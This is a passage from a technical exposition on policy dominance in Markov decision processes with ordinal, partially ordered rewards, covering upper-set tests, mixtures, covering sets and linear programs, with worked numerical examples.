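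By the theorem, for counting vectors with equal totals, $N$ weakly dominates $N'$ exactly when $N'$ can be turned into $N$ by moving amounts only from lower levels to higher ones. Moving one unit from $w$ to $b$ and one from $w$ to $x$ turns H into F. Turning G into F would require a move from $y$ to $x$, which the partial order doesn't permit.

One direction of the theorem is easy, because moving a unit upward never takes it out of an upper set. The other direction is harder. With a complete ranking, one can match the two distributions quantile by quantile, but *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) notes that the proof for partial orders is non-trivial even on a finite set. Koperberg (2022), in *Couplings and Matchings*, gives a combinatorial proof for finite sets and shows that the result is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, which gives a condition for pairing every member of one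 group with an acceptable member of another.

Finding the moves is a maximum-flow problem, where the task is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink through a network with limited capacities. The planner makes two copies of the levels. An edge of capacity $N'_i$ runs from the source to level $i$ in the first copy, and an edge of capacity $N_j$ runs from level $j$ in the second copy to the sink. Unlimited edges connect $i$ to $j$ whenever $j$ is the same level or ranks above it. The first policy dominates exactly when the maximum flow equals the common total. For the 22 levels when $k = 20$, this network has 46 nodes, and standard algorithms solve it easily. *Stochastic monotonicity from an Eulerian viewpoint* (2014) instead uses a flow on a directed graph that encodes the order itself, which needs only one node per level.

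A failed test also shows the planner which upper set prevents the elimination. Koperberg proves a version of the theorem with a deficit, and *A Unified Stability Theory for Classical and Monotone Markov Chains* (2024) has the corresponding formula, in which the largest share that can move upward or stay in place is one minus the largest violation over upper sets. In moving from G to F, at most 9 of the 10 units can move upward or stay in place, because G has 5 units in $\{b,y\}$ and F has 4. The planner can then ask the operator whether $x$ ranks above $y$.

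### Goals for a whole run

Rahmani and his co-authors apply these ideas to goals that a robot achieves over a whole run, such as visiting one place before another. Their outcomes are classes of complete histories, so the order of events can matter, whereas a vector of counts does not record order. Each policy gives a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the upper-set test applies to these probabilities just as it does to counts.

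Their example is a bee robot that pollinates flowers in Bob's garden. Bob most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another type ($p_1$). The worst outcome ($p_4$) is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. The two outcomes in between are that it pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids ($p_2$), and that it pollinates only tulips ($p_3$). Bob does not rank these two against each other, so the order has the same shape as the one on $b$, $x$, $y$ and $w$ above.

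The user states the goals in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next" and "until". The method translates them into a preference automaton, a finite machine that reads the events of a run and tracks what matters for the goals. The automaton has a partial order on groups of its states instead of the usual division into accepting and rejecting states. Pairing each MDP state with each automaton state gives a larger MDP in which the final state alone determines the outcome.

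Rahmani and colleagues compare policies using three stochastic orders that Massey introduced in 1987. The strong order compares the probabilities of all upper sets. The weak order uses only the sets formed by taking each outcome in turn and including every outcome at least as good as it. The third order, which may be called weak-star, uses the sets formed by taking each outcome in turn and excluding it and everything below it. For Bob's goals, the weak order omits $\{p_1,p_2,p_3\}$ and the weak-star order omits $\{p_1\}$. "Weak" here means that the order uses fewer sets, and is unrelated to weak dominance. All three orders agree when the ranking is complete.

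With a partial ranking, the weak and weak-star orders can contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, two policies have the probabilities $(0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.5)$ for $(b,x,y,w)$. Both give $\{b,x\}$ probability 0.5 and $\{b,y\}$ probability 0.3. The second policy gives $\{b\}$ a higher probability (0.3 against 0), while the first gives $\{b,x,y\}$ a higher probability (0.8 against 0.5). The weak order therefore ranks the second policy higher, the weak-star order ranks the first higher, and the strong order leaves them incomparable.

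The reason is that, with $u_b = 1$ and $u_w = 0$, the first policy is better by $0.3(u_x + u_y - 1)$. For these four outcomes, the weak order is equivalent to dominance under the extra assumption $u_x + u_y \le 1$, and the weak-star order is equivalent to dominance under $u_x + u_y \ge 1$. Neither assumption follows from the partial ranking, so only the strong order justifies elimination in the sense used so far. The other two orders are safer for choosing a policy than for discarding one, because a policy that is undominated in either is also undominated in the strong order. This holds because each smaller family of sets still determines the probability of every single outcome.

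### Planning with several objectives

For each of the three orders, the method builds a multi-objective MDP in which each objective is the probability of reaching one set in the family. The paper proves that every policy that is Pareto optimal for these objectives is undominated in the chosen order, so a planner can use existing multi-objective solvers. The weak order needs at most one objective per outcome, while the strong order can need exponentially many. The max-flow test helps little in finding a policy, since it only compares two given ones. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022), the earlier version of this work, used only the weak order.

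In the garden experiment, the robot can fly for 12 steps, must hide from a roaming bird and cannot pollinate in the rain. The combined MDP has 36,649 states. For each order, the 2024 paper drew 1,000 random weight vectors and, for each one, computed the policy with the highest weighted sum of objectives. No policy dominated another, but this is mainly a check on the program, since a policy that maximises a sum with positive weights cannot be dominated.

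One policy gives $(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4)$ the probabilities $(0.110, 0.689, 0.181, 0.020)$ and another gives them $(0.239, 0.011, 0.741, 0.009)$. If Bob decided that $p_3$ is better than $p_2$, the second policy would dominate the first. If he decided the opposite, they would remain incomparable, because the second still has the higher chance of $p_1$. So asking Bob to compare $p_2$ and $p_3$ might or might not eliminate a policy.

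Using equal weights to pick one policy implies different values under each order, so the choice is not neutral. With these weights, an outcome's value is the share of the objectives that include it. The table shows the differences for the harder variant, in which the robot moves as intended with probability only 0.7.

| Order | Implied value of $p_2$ and $p_3$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
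| Weak | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weak-star | 2/3 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

As the middle outcomes become more valuable, the robot gives up its small chance of $p_1$ to reduce the risk of $p_4$. This is the same placeholder problem as in the two-state example, because the choice of order has supplied numbers that Bob never gave.

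The rule for runs that achieve several goals also needs care. It compares the most preferred goals that each run achieves, and counts one run as at least as good as another if each of the first run's goals is at least as good as some goal of the second. Suppose Bob had listed "pollinate orchids" and "pollinate daisies" as goals that cannot be ranked against each other. A run that pollinates only orchids is then at least as good as one that pollinates both, because both runs pollinate orchids. But the run that pollinates both is not at least as good as the orchid-only run, because "pollinate daisies" is not at least as good as "pollinate orchids". Taken literally, the rule therefore ranks doing both strictly below doing one. A modeller can avoid this by adding "pollinate both" as a separate goal above the other two. The experiment is unaffected because no run can achieve more than one of Bob's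 four actual goals.

### Opponents and less orderly preferences

In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) study games in which two players have opposite partial orders over the same goals. They compare strategies by the least preferred runs that can occur, regardless of how probable those runs are. To avoid solving a multi-objective game, they give each outcome a rank: 0 if no outcome is better, 1 if none is better once the rank-0 outcomes are removed, and so on. They prove that this rank alone is enough to find the strategies they want.

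Replacing the partial order with ranks would not be safe for eliminating policies under the upper-set test, because ranks can order rewards that the partial order leaves incomparable. If $b$ is above $x$ and $y$, and $x$ is above $z$, then $y$ has rank 1 and $z$ has rank 2, although the partial order doesn't compare them. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that rank doesn't capture the full complexity of incomplete preferences.

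*Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) also uses preference automata for games. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) does not require preferences to form an order, so they may even be cyclic. The upper-set test cannot express a strict cycle. If $p$ is better than $q$, $q$ better than $r$ and $r$ better than $p$, any upper set that contains one of them contains all three, so they count as equally good under the test.

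## Is every undominated policy optimal for some reward function?

If a policy is optimal for some strictly ordered reward, no other policy can strictly dominate it. The converse is false for a finite list of policies, so a policy can remain after elimination without being optimal for any strictly ordered reward.

| Policy | Counting vector | Cumulative vector | Value when $u_1 = 1$, $u_3 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
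| A | (5, 0, 5) | (5, 5, 10) | $5$ |
| B | (0, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 10) | $10u_2$ |
| C | (2, 5, 3) | (2, 7, 10) | $2 + 5u_2$ |

None of the three policies dominates another, since in each pair one has the larger first cumulative count and the other has the larger second. But C is worth at least as much as A only if $u_2 \ge 0.6$, and at least as much as B only if $u_2 \le 0.4$, which cannot both hold. At $u_2 = 0.5$, for example, A and B are each worth 5 and C is worth 4.5. C is therefore undominated but not potentially optimal, meaning that no admissible reward function makes it optimal.

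The literature doesn't always distinguish these two properties. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) call a policy "nondominated" if it is optimal for some feasible reward, so C would count as dominated under their definition. They illustrate this by plotting value against a one-dimensional reward, with one straight line per policy. A policy is potentially optimal if its line is the highest, or tied for highest, at some reward. C's line passes just below the point where A's and B's lines cross.

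### Dominance by a mixture

Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin at the start and follows A on heads and B on tails. The expected counts are $(2.5, 5, 2.5)$ and the cumulative counts are $(2.5, 7.5, 10)$, so this mixture strictly dominates C. Its value is $2.5 + 5u_2$, which is 0.5 more than C's for every $u_2$. Any probability of A from 0.4 to 0.6 also works.

The general result is that a policy on a finite list is optimal for some strictly ordered reward exactly when no mixture of policies on the list strictly dominates it. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove this in a setting where a person chooses among finitely many actions and the utility of each action depends linearly on an unknown "situation". Here the actions are policies and the situations are reward functions. The set of situations must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of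 its members. (Cheng and Börgers use "weak dominance" for what is here called strict dominance.)

The short half of the proof is that a strictly dominated policy is never optimal for a strictly ordered reward. If a mixture strictly dominates a policy, the mixture has a higher value than the policy under every such reward. A mixture's value is the average of its policies' values, so under each reward at least one of those policies also has a higher value than the dominated policy.

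For the other half, start with C. For each $u_2$, plot the point whose coordinates are the advantages of A and B over C:

$$(V_A - V_C,\; V_B - V_C) = (3 - 5u_2,\; 5u_2 - 2).$$

C is optimal if the point lies in the quadrant where both coordinates are at most 0. As $u_2$ rises from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from $(3, -2)$ to $(-2, 3)$ and never enters that quadrant. A line can therefore separate the path from the quadrant, and the direction perpendicular to this line gives the weights of a dominating mixture. Here the two coordinates always add up to 1, so equal weights give an average advantage of 0.5.

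The same construction works with any number of policies. Take a policy with value $V(u)$ under the reward function $u$, and let $V_1(u), \dots, V_m(u)$ be the values of the other policies. The vectors of advantages $V_j(u) - V(u)$, for all strictly ordered $u$, form a convex set because the values are linear in $u$. If the policy is never optimal, this set contains no vector whose components are all at most 0. A separating-hyperplane theorem that Cheng and Börgers take from Fishburn's work of 1975 then gives weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ such that

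$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j\,[V_j(u) - V(u)] \ge 0$$

for every strictly ordered $u$, with a strict inequality for at least one. None of the weights is negative, because the region on the other side of the hyperplane extends without limit in every negative direction. The planner can therefore scale them to add up to 1 and use them as probabilities. The resulting mixture is at least as good as the policy under every strictly ordered reward and, by continuity, under rewards with ties as well. It is better under at least one, so it strictly dominates the policy.

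The proof shows that the weights exist, and a linear program can find them. The proof uses only the linearity of the values and the convexity of the set of rewards, so it also applies when the ranking is partial. In that case, the mixture must pass the upper-set test.

With $n$ reward levels, any policy dominated by a mixture is dominated by a mixture of at most $n-1$ policies. A cumulative vector has $n-1$ components that can vary. Starting from the dominating mixture's vector, the planner can increase all of these components together until the vector reaches the boundary of the set of mixtures. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point on that boundary is a mixture of at most $n-1$ policies. With two levels, a single policy is therefore enough, so every undominated policy is optimal. With three levels, two policies are enough, as they were for C.

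### Rewards that may tie

More policies are potentially optimal if the planner allows ranked levels to have equal values. For example, $(3, 4, 3)$ strictly dominates $(2, 5, 3)$, but if they are the only candidates, $(2, 5, 3)$ is still optimal for the reward function $(1, 1, 0)$.

With ties allowed, a policy is optimal for some admissible reward function exactly when no mixture has a higher value under every admissible reward function. The threshold rewards show that such a mixture would need a larger $C_i$ at every level except the last. The proof differs only in that the set of admissible reward functions now includes its boundary, so the advantage vectors form a closed and bounded set. We can then choose a hyperplane with a gap between it and this set, which makes the weighted sum positive for every admissible reward function.

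Constant rewards must be excluded because they give the same value to all policies with the same total count, so every policy would be optimal and the question would be trivial. In the proof, a constant reward would add the zero vector to the set of advantages, but the set must not intersect the region that contains the zero vector. The scale with $u_1 = 1$ and $u_n = 0$ already rules out constant rewards.

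Post (2001) faces a similar choice of definitions when he compares investment portfolios in *Testing for Stochastic Dominance with Diversification Possibilities*. He requires a dominating portfolio to be better for every utility function he considers, while the traditional definition requires it to be better for at least one and no worse for the rest. He argues that the difference hardly matters for data on returns, because arbitrarily small changes to the data can make the two definitions agree.

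That argument is less reassuring for MDPs, where exact ties between policies often come from the structure of the problem. If a robot can't reach any place that earns $r_1$, then $C_1 = 0$ for all its policies, and they all tie under the reward function in which only $r_1$ is worth anything. Every policy is then potentially optimal if rewards are allowed to be equal, however badly it does at the other levels. A planner who is sure that the ranking is strict should therefore use the test for strictly ordered rewards.

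### Convex stochastic dominance

Fishburn developed the mixture condition for probability distributions under the name convex stochastic dominance. *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions* (1974) treats the continuous case. A companion paper, *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets* (1974), covers finitely many outcomes, which is closer to the problem here because there are finitely many reward levels. Post explains that when there are more than two alternatives, one can be inefficient even if no single other alternative dominates it. Fishburn's condition is both necessary and sufficient.

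Investment research has separate names for the two sets of survivors. *An Efficient Algorithm to Determine Stochastic Dominance Admissible Sets* (1979) presents a method for finding the "admissible" alternatives, which correspond to the undominated policies here. *On determination of stochastic dominance optimal sets* (Bawa and colleagues, 1985) provides algorithms that apply Fishburn's condition to a finite list of alternatives to find the "optimal" set, which excludes cases like C.

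Mixing investments in this sense means choosing one at random, which differs from holding a diversified portfolio. Suppose one asset pays 2 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and another pays 2 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. Holding half of each pays 1 for certain, while choosing one by coin toss pays 2 or 0. Post's tests allow for diversification, but they depend on the utility function being concave, and he expects a first-order version to be harder. Policies don't raise this difficulty because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its policies, whatever numbers the rewards have.

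### Randomised policies

The planner can use a mixture to eliminate C only if the mixture is itself an available policy. Tossing a coin at the start and remembering the result would work, but a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone has no such memory. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, describe results that make the memory unnecessary. For a fixed distribution $\mu$ of starting states, the occupancy measures $Q$ of all policies, including those that use memory, are the non-negative solutions of

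$$\sum_{a} Q(x,a) = \mu(x) + \gamma \sum_{y}\sum_{a} P(x \mid y,a)\,Q(y,a) \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

The equation sets the expected visits to each state equal to the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Its non-negative solutions form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The corners are the occupancy measures of policies that always take the same action in a given state. Every other point is the occupancy measure of a policy that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

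Counting vectors are sums of entries of the occupancy measure, so like occupancy measures they form a polytope, which contains every mixture of them. If the planner allows randomised policies, a policy is undominated for a fixed start exactly when it is optimal for some strictly ordered reward. The planner can then eliminate C because a single randomised policy dominates it.

The probabilities that such a policy uses generally differ from the weights of the mixture. In the earlier two-state example with discount factor 0.5, always taking $a$ in state 1 gives the counts $(0, 2, 0)$ and always taking $b$ gives $(1.6, 0, 0.4)$. An equal mixture has the counts $(0.8, 1, 0.2)$, with 1 expected use of $a$ and 0.8 expected uses of $b$. A policy matches it by choosing $a$ with probability $1/1.8 = 5/9$ on every visit to state 1. Choosing $a$ and $b$ with equal probability on each visit would instead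 match a mixture with weight 4/9 on always taking $a$, because $b$ sometimes leads away from state 1.

Randomising on every visit to a state gives the same expected counts as choosing a policy with one toss at the start, but not the same probabilities of whole histories. Denardo and colleagues mention an MDP with two deterministic policies in which randomising by state cannot reproduce the history probabilities of a mixture. This difference does not affect dominance on expected counts.

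A dominating policy needs little randomisation. If a problem with $K$ constraints has a solution, it has an optimal policy that uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one. Feinberg and Shwartz proved this theorem, and Denardo and colleagues restate it. To find a policy that dominates C, the planner can maximise one cumulative count while requiring the other $n-2$ to be at least as large as C's. With three levels there is only one such constraint, so if any policy dominates C, there is also one that does so while randomising between two actions in at most one state.

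A deterministic policy can be like C even though its occupancy measure is a corner of the occupancy polytope and every corner is the unique best point for some linear function. Such a function amounts to a reward chosen separately for each state-action pair. An ordinal reward MDP doesn't allow this, because all pairs at the same level must have the same reward and the values of the levels must follow the ranking. Adding up the occupancy measure's entries for each level can place a corner of the occupancy polytope in the interior of the polytope of counts.

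### When only deterministic policies are allowed

An operator may insist on a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, perhaps because such a policy is easier to check. C then remains undominated, and whether the planner can safely drop it depends on when the value of the middle reward becomes known.

If the planner will learn $u_2$ before choosing, C is useless, because A or B will be better. If the planner has to choose first, C may be the most sensible of the three. A falls short of the best policy by 5 when $u_2 = 1$, and B falls short by 5 when $u_2 = 0$, but C never falls short by more than 3. The equal mixture of A and B would never fall short by more than 2.5, but the operator has ruled it out. Potential optimality is therefore too strict for a planner who must commit to a deterministic policy without knowing the rewards.

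A fixed schedule can sometimes replace randomisation. At a discount factor of 0.5, a schedule that earns $r_1$ at the first step and $r_3$ at every later step has the counts $(1, 0, 1)$. A fair coin toss between earning $r_1$ forever and earning $r_3$ forever has the same expected counts. The schedule is deterministic, but its action depends on the time as well as the state, so it isn't in a list of policies that fix one action per state.

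### Covering sets

A planner who will learn the rewards before choosing a policy needs only a covering set, a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every admissible reward function. For the list A, B and C, $\{A, B\}$ is a covering set.

A covering set can also leave out policies that are potentially optimal. Suppose the list also includes a policy M with the counts $(2.5, 5, 2.5)$. M is worth $2.5 + 5u_2$, which is at least as much as A only when $u_2 \ge 0.5$ and at least as much as B only when $u_2 \le 0.5$. M is therefore optimal only at $u_2 = 0.5$, where A and B are optimal too. No mixture strictly dominates M, but a planner who has A and B can drop it without loss. Similarly, if two policies have identical counts, a covering set needs at most one of them.

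Cheng and Börgers identify the policies that cannot be dropped. They call an action uniquely optimal if it is better than all the others in some situation, and they prove that this holds exactly when no mixture of the other actions strictly dominates it or has the same utility in every situation. M is not uniquely optimal because an equal mixture of A and B has the same value as M under every reward function.

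Every covering set must contain all the uniquely optimal policies. On a finite list where no two policies have the same counting vector, these policies also form a covering set, which is then the smallest one. Suppose several policies tie for best under some reward function. Two different counting vectors tie only on a thin slice of the reward functions, so a single policy is best under some reward functions arbitrarily close to this one. Because the list is finite, some sequence of these converges to the original reward function with the same policy best throughout. By continuity, that policy is also optimal under the original reward function.

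The difference between the two sets is largest when randomised policies are allowed. Every mixture of A and B is optimal at $u_2 = 0.5$, so infinitely many policies are potentially optimal, yet two are enough to cover every reward. Regan and Boutilier's definition of nondominated policies also includes randomised ones, so taken literally it gives an infinite set whenever policies with different occupancy measures tie for best under some reward. The finite sets they compute are covering sets, because their algorithm adds one optimal policy whenever it finds a reward for which the current set has none.

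### When beliefs are free as well

In *Pure Strategy Dominance*, Börgers (1993) studies games in which, as here, only the order of the outcomes is known, but his test doesn't need mixtures. An observer knows how a player ranks the outcomes, but not the player's utility numbers or beliefs about what the opponent will do. The observer asks which strategies could be best replies for some belief and some utility numbers that fit the ranking.

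*Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) restates Börgers's condition and extends it to games with several moves. A strategy $s$ is dominated in Börgers's sense if, for every non-empty set $Q$ of the opponent's strategies, some pure strategy gives at least as good an outcome as $s$ against every member of $Q$ and a better outcome against at least one. A pure strategy involves no randomisation, and the dominating strategy may differ for each $Q$. With several opponents, $Q$ is formed by taking a set of strategies for each opponent and including every combination of them. The theorem is that $s$ is a best reply for some utility numbers and some belief exactly when it is not dominated in this sense.

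For example, suppose the opponent can play left or right. Compared with $s$, strategy $t$ gives a better outcome against left and the same outcome against right, while $t'$ gives the same outcome against left and a better one against right. Neither is better than $s$ in both cases, but $s$ is dominated in Börgers's sense, because $t$ weakly dominates $s$ on $Q$ if $Q$ contains left, and $t'$ does if $Q$ contains only right. Without $t'$, $s$ would survive, since it is a best reply for a player who is certain that the opponent will play right.

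Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, give an example that starts like A, B and C. A person can bet on Argentina, bet on Germany or not bet. A winning bet has utility 2, a losing bet 0 and not betting $v$, where $v$ lies between 0 and 2. Neither bet dominates not betting. If $v$ is known to be 0.8, not betting is never optimal, because tossing a coin to choose a team has an expected utility of 1 whichever team wins. But if only the ranking is known, $v$ could be 1 or more, and not betting is then optimal for someone who thinks both teams are equally likely to win.

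The proof of Börgers's theorem shows how much the freedom to choose beliefs helps. Suppose $s$ is a best reply to some belief, and let $Q$ be the set of the opponent's strategies that have positive probability under that belief. No pure strategy can dominate $s$ on $Q$, because a strategy that did would have a higher expected utility than $s$ under the same belief.

For the converse, suppose that no pure strategy dominates $s$ on some finite set $Q$. Number the outcomes from worst to best and give the outcome with rank $k$ the utility $-M^{-k}$, where $M$ is at least 2 and at least the number of strategies in $Q$. Let $k(q)$ be the rank of the outcome that $s$ gives against $q$, and choose a belief that gives each $q$ in $Q$ a probability proportional to $M^{k(q)}$. Any other pure strategy either gives equally good outcomes throughout $Q$ or does worse than $s$ against some $q$. In the second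 case, each loss times $M^{k(q)}$ is at least $M - 1$, and each gain times $M^{k(q)}$ is less than 1. The strategy can gain against at most $M - 1$ strategies in $Q$, so its gains never outweigh its loss, and $s$ is a best reply.

This construction fits the belief to the strategy, which is impossible in an ordinal reward MDP because the transition probabilities are known. They determine that C yields the three levels in the proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, whatever numbers the rewards have. Raising $u_2$ helps C against A but helps B twice as much. If any belief were allowed, C would survive, because someone certain of circumstances in which C yields the best reward could not do better.

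The game theorists Hillas and Kohlberg point out that, if the set of a player's possible beliefs is convex, a strategy is best for some belief in the set exactly when no mixture of strategies is better for every belief in it. Their result assumes that the utilities are known, while an ordinal reward MDP assumes that the probabilities are known. In both cases, expected utility is linear in the unknown quantity, so comparing against mixtures is the right test. When both are unknown, expected utility depends on products of probabilities and utilities. The possible products don't form a convex set, so the separating-hyperplane argument no longer applies.

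Convexity can also fail in an ordinal reward MDP if the planner has either-or information about the rewards. Suppose a policy is meant for one of two users, and the middle reward is worth 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to the second. A policy D with the counts $(2.8, 5, 2.2)$ is worth 4.3 to the first user and 6.3 to the second. Policy A is worth 5 to both, and policy B is worth 3 to the first and 7 to the second, so D is optimal for neither user. But no mixture of A and B dominates D, because it would need a weight of at least 0.65 on A to match D for the first user and at most 0.35 to match it for the second. A planner with such information should look for the best policy for each user separately.

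## How is a given list of policies tested?

Once a planner has the counting vectors of a finite list of policies, it can eliminate dominated policies using only arithmetic and a few small linear programs. The five policies below have four reward levels and a total count of 10. At first the planner knows only the order of the levels.

| Policy | Counting vector | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $C_1 + C_2 + C_3$ |
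|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | (4, 1, 1, 4) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| $\pi_2$ | (3, 1, 1, 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| $\pi_3$ | (1, 6, 2, 1) | 1 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| $\pi_4$ | (0, 4, 6, 0) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| $\pi_5$ | (2, 3, 2, 3) | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

### Comparing pairs

To check whether one policy weakly dominates another, the planner compares their values of $C_1$, then $C_2$, and so on up to $C_{n-1}$, stopping as soon as the first policy falls behind. A list of $m$ policies has $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, so 1,000 policies and 10 levels require at most about 9 million comparisons of two numbers, which a computer can do quickly.

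Sorting the list first avoids at least half of these comparisons. A policy that strictly dominates another also has a larger sum of cumulative counts, so the planner can sort by this sum, largest first, and compare each policy only with the remaining policies above it. In the example, $\pi_3$ stays because it has the largest sum. $\pi_1$ stays because it has a larger $C_1$ than $\pi_3$, and $\pi_4$ stays because it has the largest $C_3$ of all. $\pi_5$ stays because it has a larger $C_1$ than $\pi_3$, a larger $C_3$ than $\pi_1$, and the same sum as $\pi_4$, which therefore cannot strictly dominate it. Only $\pi_2$ is eliminated, because $\pi_1$ is larger by one in every column.

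The planner can also get the cumulative counts directly from the MDP. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) replaces each reward with a vector that has a 1 for its own level and every level below it. With four levels numbered from the best, $r_2$ becomes $(0, 1, 1, 1)$. The usual value equations then return $C$ instead of $N$, so the planner can use existing multi-objective software unchanged.

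### Searching for a reward or a mixture

Four policies remain, and some may not be optimal for any reward function. Before solving any linear program, the planner can check which policy is best under each threshold reward. Policy $\pi_1$ has the largest $C_1$, $\pi_3$ the largest $C_2$ and $\pi_4$ the largest $C_3$, with no ties. Each is still best after a small change that makes the threshold reward strictly ordered, so all three are potentially optimal and only $\pi_5$ needs further testing.

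Regan and Boutilier use a linear program that looks for a reward function under which a given policy beats a set of others by the largest possible margin $\delta$. For a policy with counting vector $N$ and the other vectors $N^{(j)}$ on the list, it is

$$\max_{u,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (N - N^{(j)})\cdot u \ge \delta \ \text{ for every } j, \quad u \text{ admissible}.$$

If each state-action pair can have its own reward, the program has $|S||A| + 1$ variables, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ordinal rewards, the only variables are the $n-2$ unknown reward values and the margin. The program has one constraint for each of the other policies, plus the constraints that define the admissible rewards.

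A policy is the only optimal one under some reward function if its best margin is positive, and is never optimal if its best margin is negative. For $\pi_5$ the best margin is $-0.5$. The planner reaches this margin with the reward values $(1, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which make $\pi_1$, $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$ each worth 5 and $\pi_5$ worth 4.5.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value whose variables are weights on the constraints of the first. Here the weights form a mixture of the other policies, and the dual maximises the mixture's smallest gain in cumulative counts over the tested policy. When only the order is known, this maximum is the best margin with its sign reversed. For $\pi_5$, equal weights on $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ give the cumulative counts $(2.5, 6, 7.5, 10)$. The gains are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the mixture dominates $\pi_5$ and the planner can remove it.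 As before, removing it assumes that the planner may randomise or will learn the rewards before choosing.

A margin of exactly 0 is harder to interpret. The policy ties for best under some reward function, but perhaps only under one that gives equal values to levels the planner ranks strictly. To settle this, the planner can maximise the total gain instead of the smallest one:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i = \sum_j \lambda_j C^{(j)}_i - C_i \ge 0, \quad \lambda_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

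This program's list includes the tested policy, so a total of 0 is always possible. If the maximum total is positive, a mixture strictly dominates the policy. If it is 0, the policy is optimal for some strictly ordered reward.

Two earlier examples show the difference. When $(2, 5, 3)$ is compared only with $(3, 4, 3)$, its best margin is 0 but the total gain is 1, so $(2, 5, 3)$ is optimal only if the top two levels tie. The policy M, with counts $(2.5, 5, 2.5)$, also has a best margin of 0 against A and B, but its total gain is 0 because it is optimal at the strictly ordered reward with $u_2 = 0.5$.

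The dual of the total-gain program no longer fixes the rewards to a scale from 0 to 1, but requires each step $u_i - u_{i+1}$ to be at least 1. Among these reward functions, it finds the one under which the policy falls least short of the best policy on the list. For $\pi_5$ the smallest shortfall is 7/3, with the reward values $(11/3, 2, 1, 0)$. The matching mixture gives weight 1/3 to $\pi_1$ and 2/3 to $\pi_3$. It differs from the equal mixture because it maximises a different quantity, but either mixture is enough to eliminate $\pi_5$.

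### Adding information about the gaps

No further test based on the order alone would eliminate $\pi_1$, $\pi_3$ or $\pi_4$. Now suppose the planner learns that $u_2 - u_3 \ge u_3 - u_4$. In the robot example, this means that the step from mildly dangerous to dangerous matters at least as much as the step from dangerous to very dangerous.

K-dominance is weak dominance when the planner knows a set $K$ of such linear constraints besides the order. It comes from interactive value iteration, a method that Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, introduced for planners who can question a user. To test whether the counting vector $v$ K-dominates $v'$, the planner solves

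$$z(v, v') = \min_u\ (v - v')\cdot u \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_1 = 1,\ u_n = 0,\ u_i \ge u_{i+1},\ \text{and } K.$$

If the minimum is at least 0, $v$ is at least as good as $v'$ under every admissible reward function. If it is negative, $v'$ is better under some admissible reward function, and the planner solves the program again with $v$ and $v'$ exchanged. If both minimums are negative, which policy is better depends on numbers the planner does not yet have. If neither is negative, the two policies have the same value under every admissible reward function.

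Each program has only $n-2$ unknowns, or two when there are four levels. Regan and Boutilier use the same calculation with the sign reversed to find the most a planner could lose by choosing one policy instead of another, which they call pairwise max regret. One policy K-dominates another when the pairwise max regret of choosing it over the other is at most zero.

For $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$ the difference in value is

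$$V_3 - V_4 = (1 + 6u_2 + 2u_3) - (4u_2 + 6u_3) = 1 + 2u_2 - 4u_3.$$

When only the order is known, the minimum difference is $-1$, at $u_2 = u_3 = 1$. With $u_4 = 0$, the new constraint is $u_2 \ge 2u_3$, so the difference is at least 1 and the planner can remove $\pi_4$. In cumulative counts, $\pi_3$ is three ahead at $C_2$ and one behind at $C_3$. Under the constraint, the step counted by $C_2$ is worth at least as much as the step counted by $C_3$, so part of the lead at $C_2$ offsets the deficit at $C_3$.

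$\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are left. Their difference in value is $3 - 5u_2 - u_3$, which is 3 for the reward values $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $-2$ for $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. Both sets of values satisfy the constraint, so neither policy dominates the other. If the planner had learned the opposite inequality, $u_2 - u_3 \le u_3 - u_4$, all three policies would have remained, since $\pi_4$ is the best of them at $(1, 1, 1, 0)$.

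Testing pairs of policies for $K$-dominance would not have replaced the mixture test. Under the new constraint, $\pi_5$ still beats $\pi_3$ at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $\pi_1$ at $(1, 1, 0.5, 0)$, so no single policy eliminates $\pi_5$. To combine the two kinds of test, the planner adds the constraints in $K$ to the margin program. Each added constraint gives the dual a variable that lets gains at one level offset losses at another, as in the comparison of $\pi_3$ with $\pi_4$.

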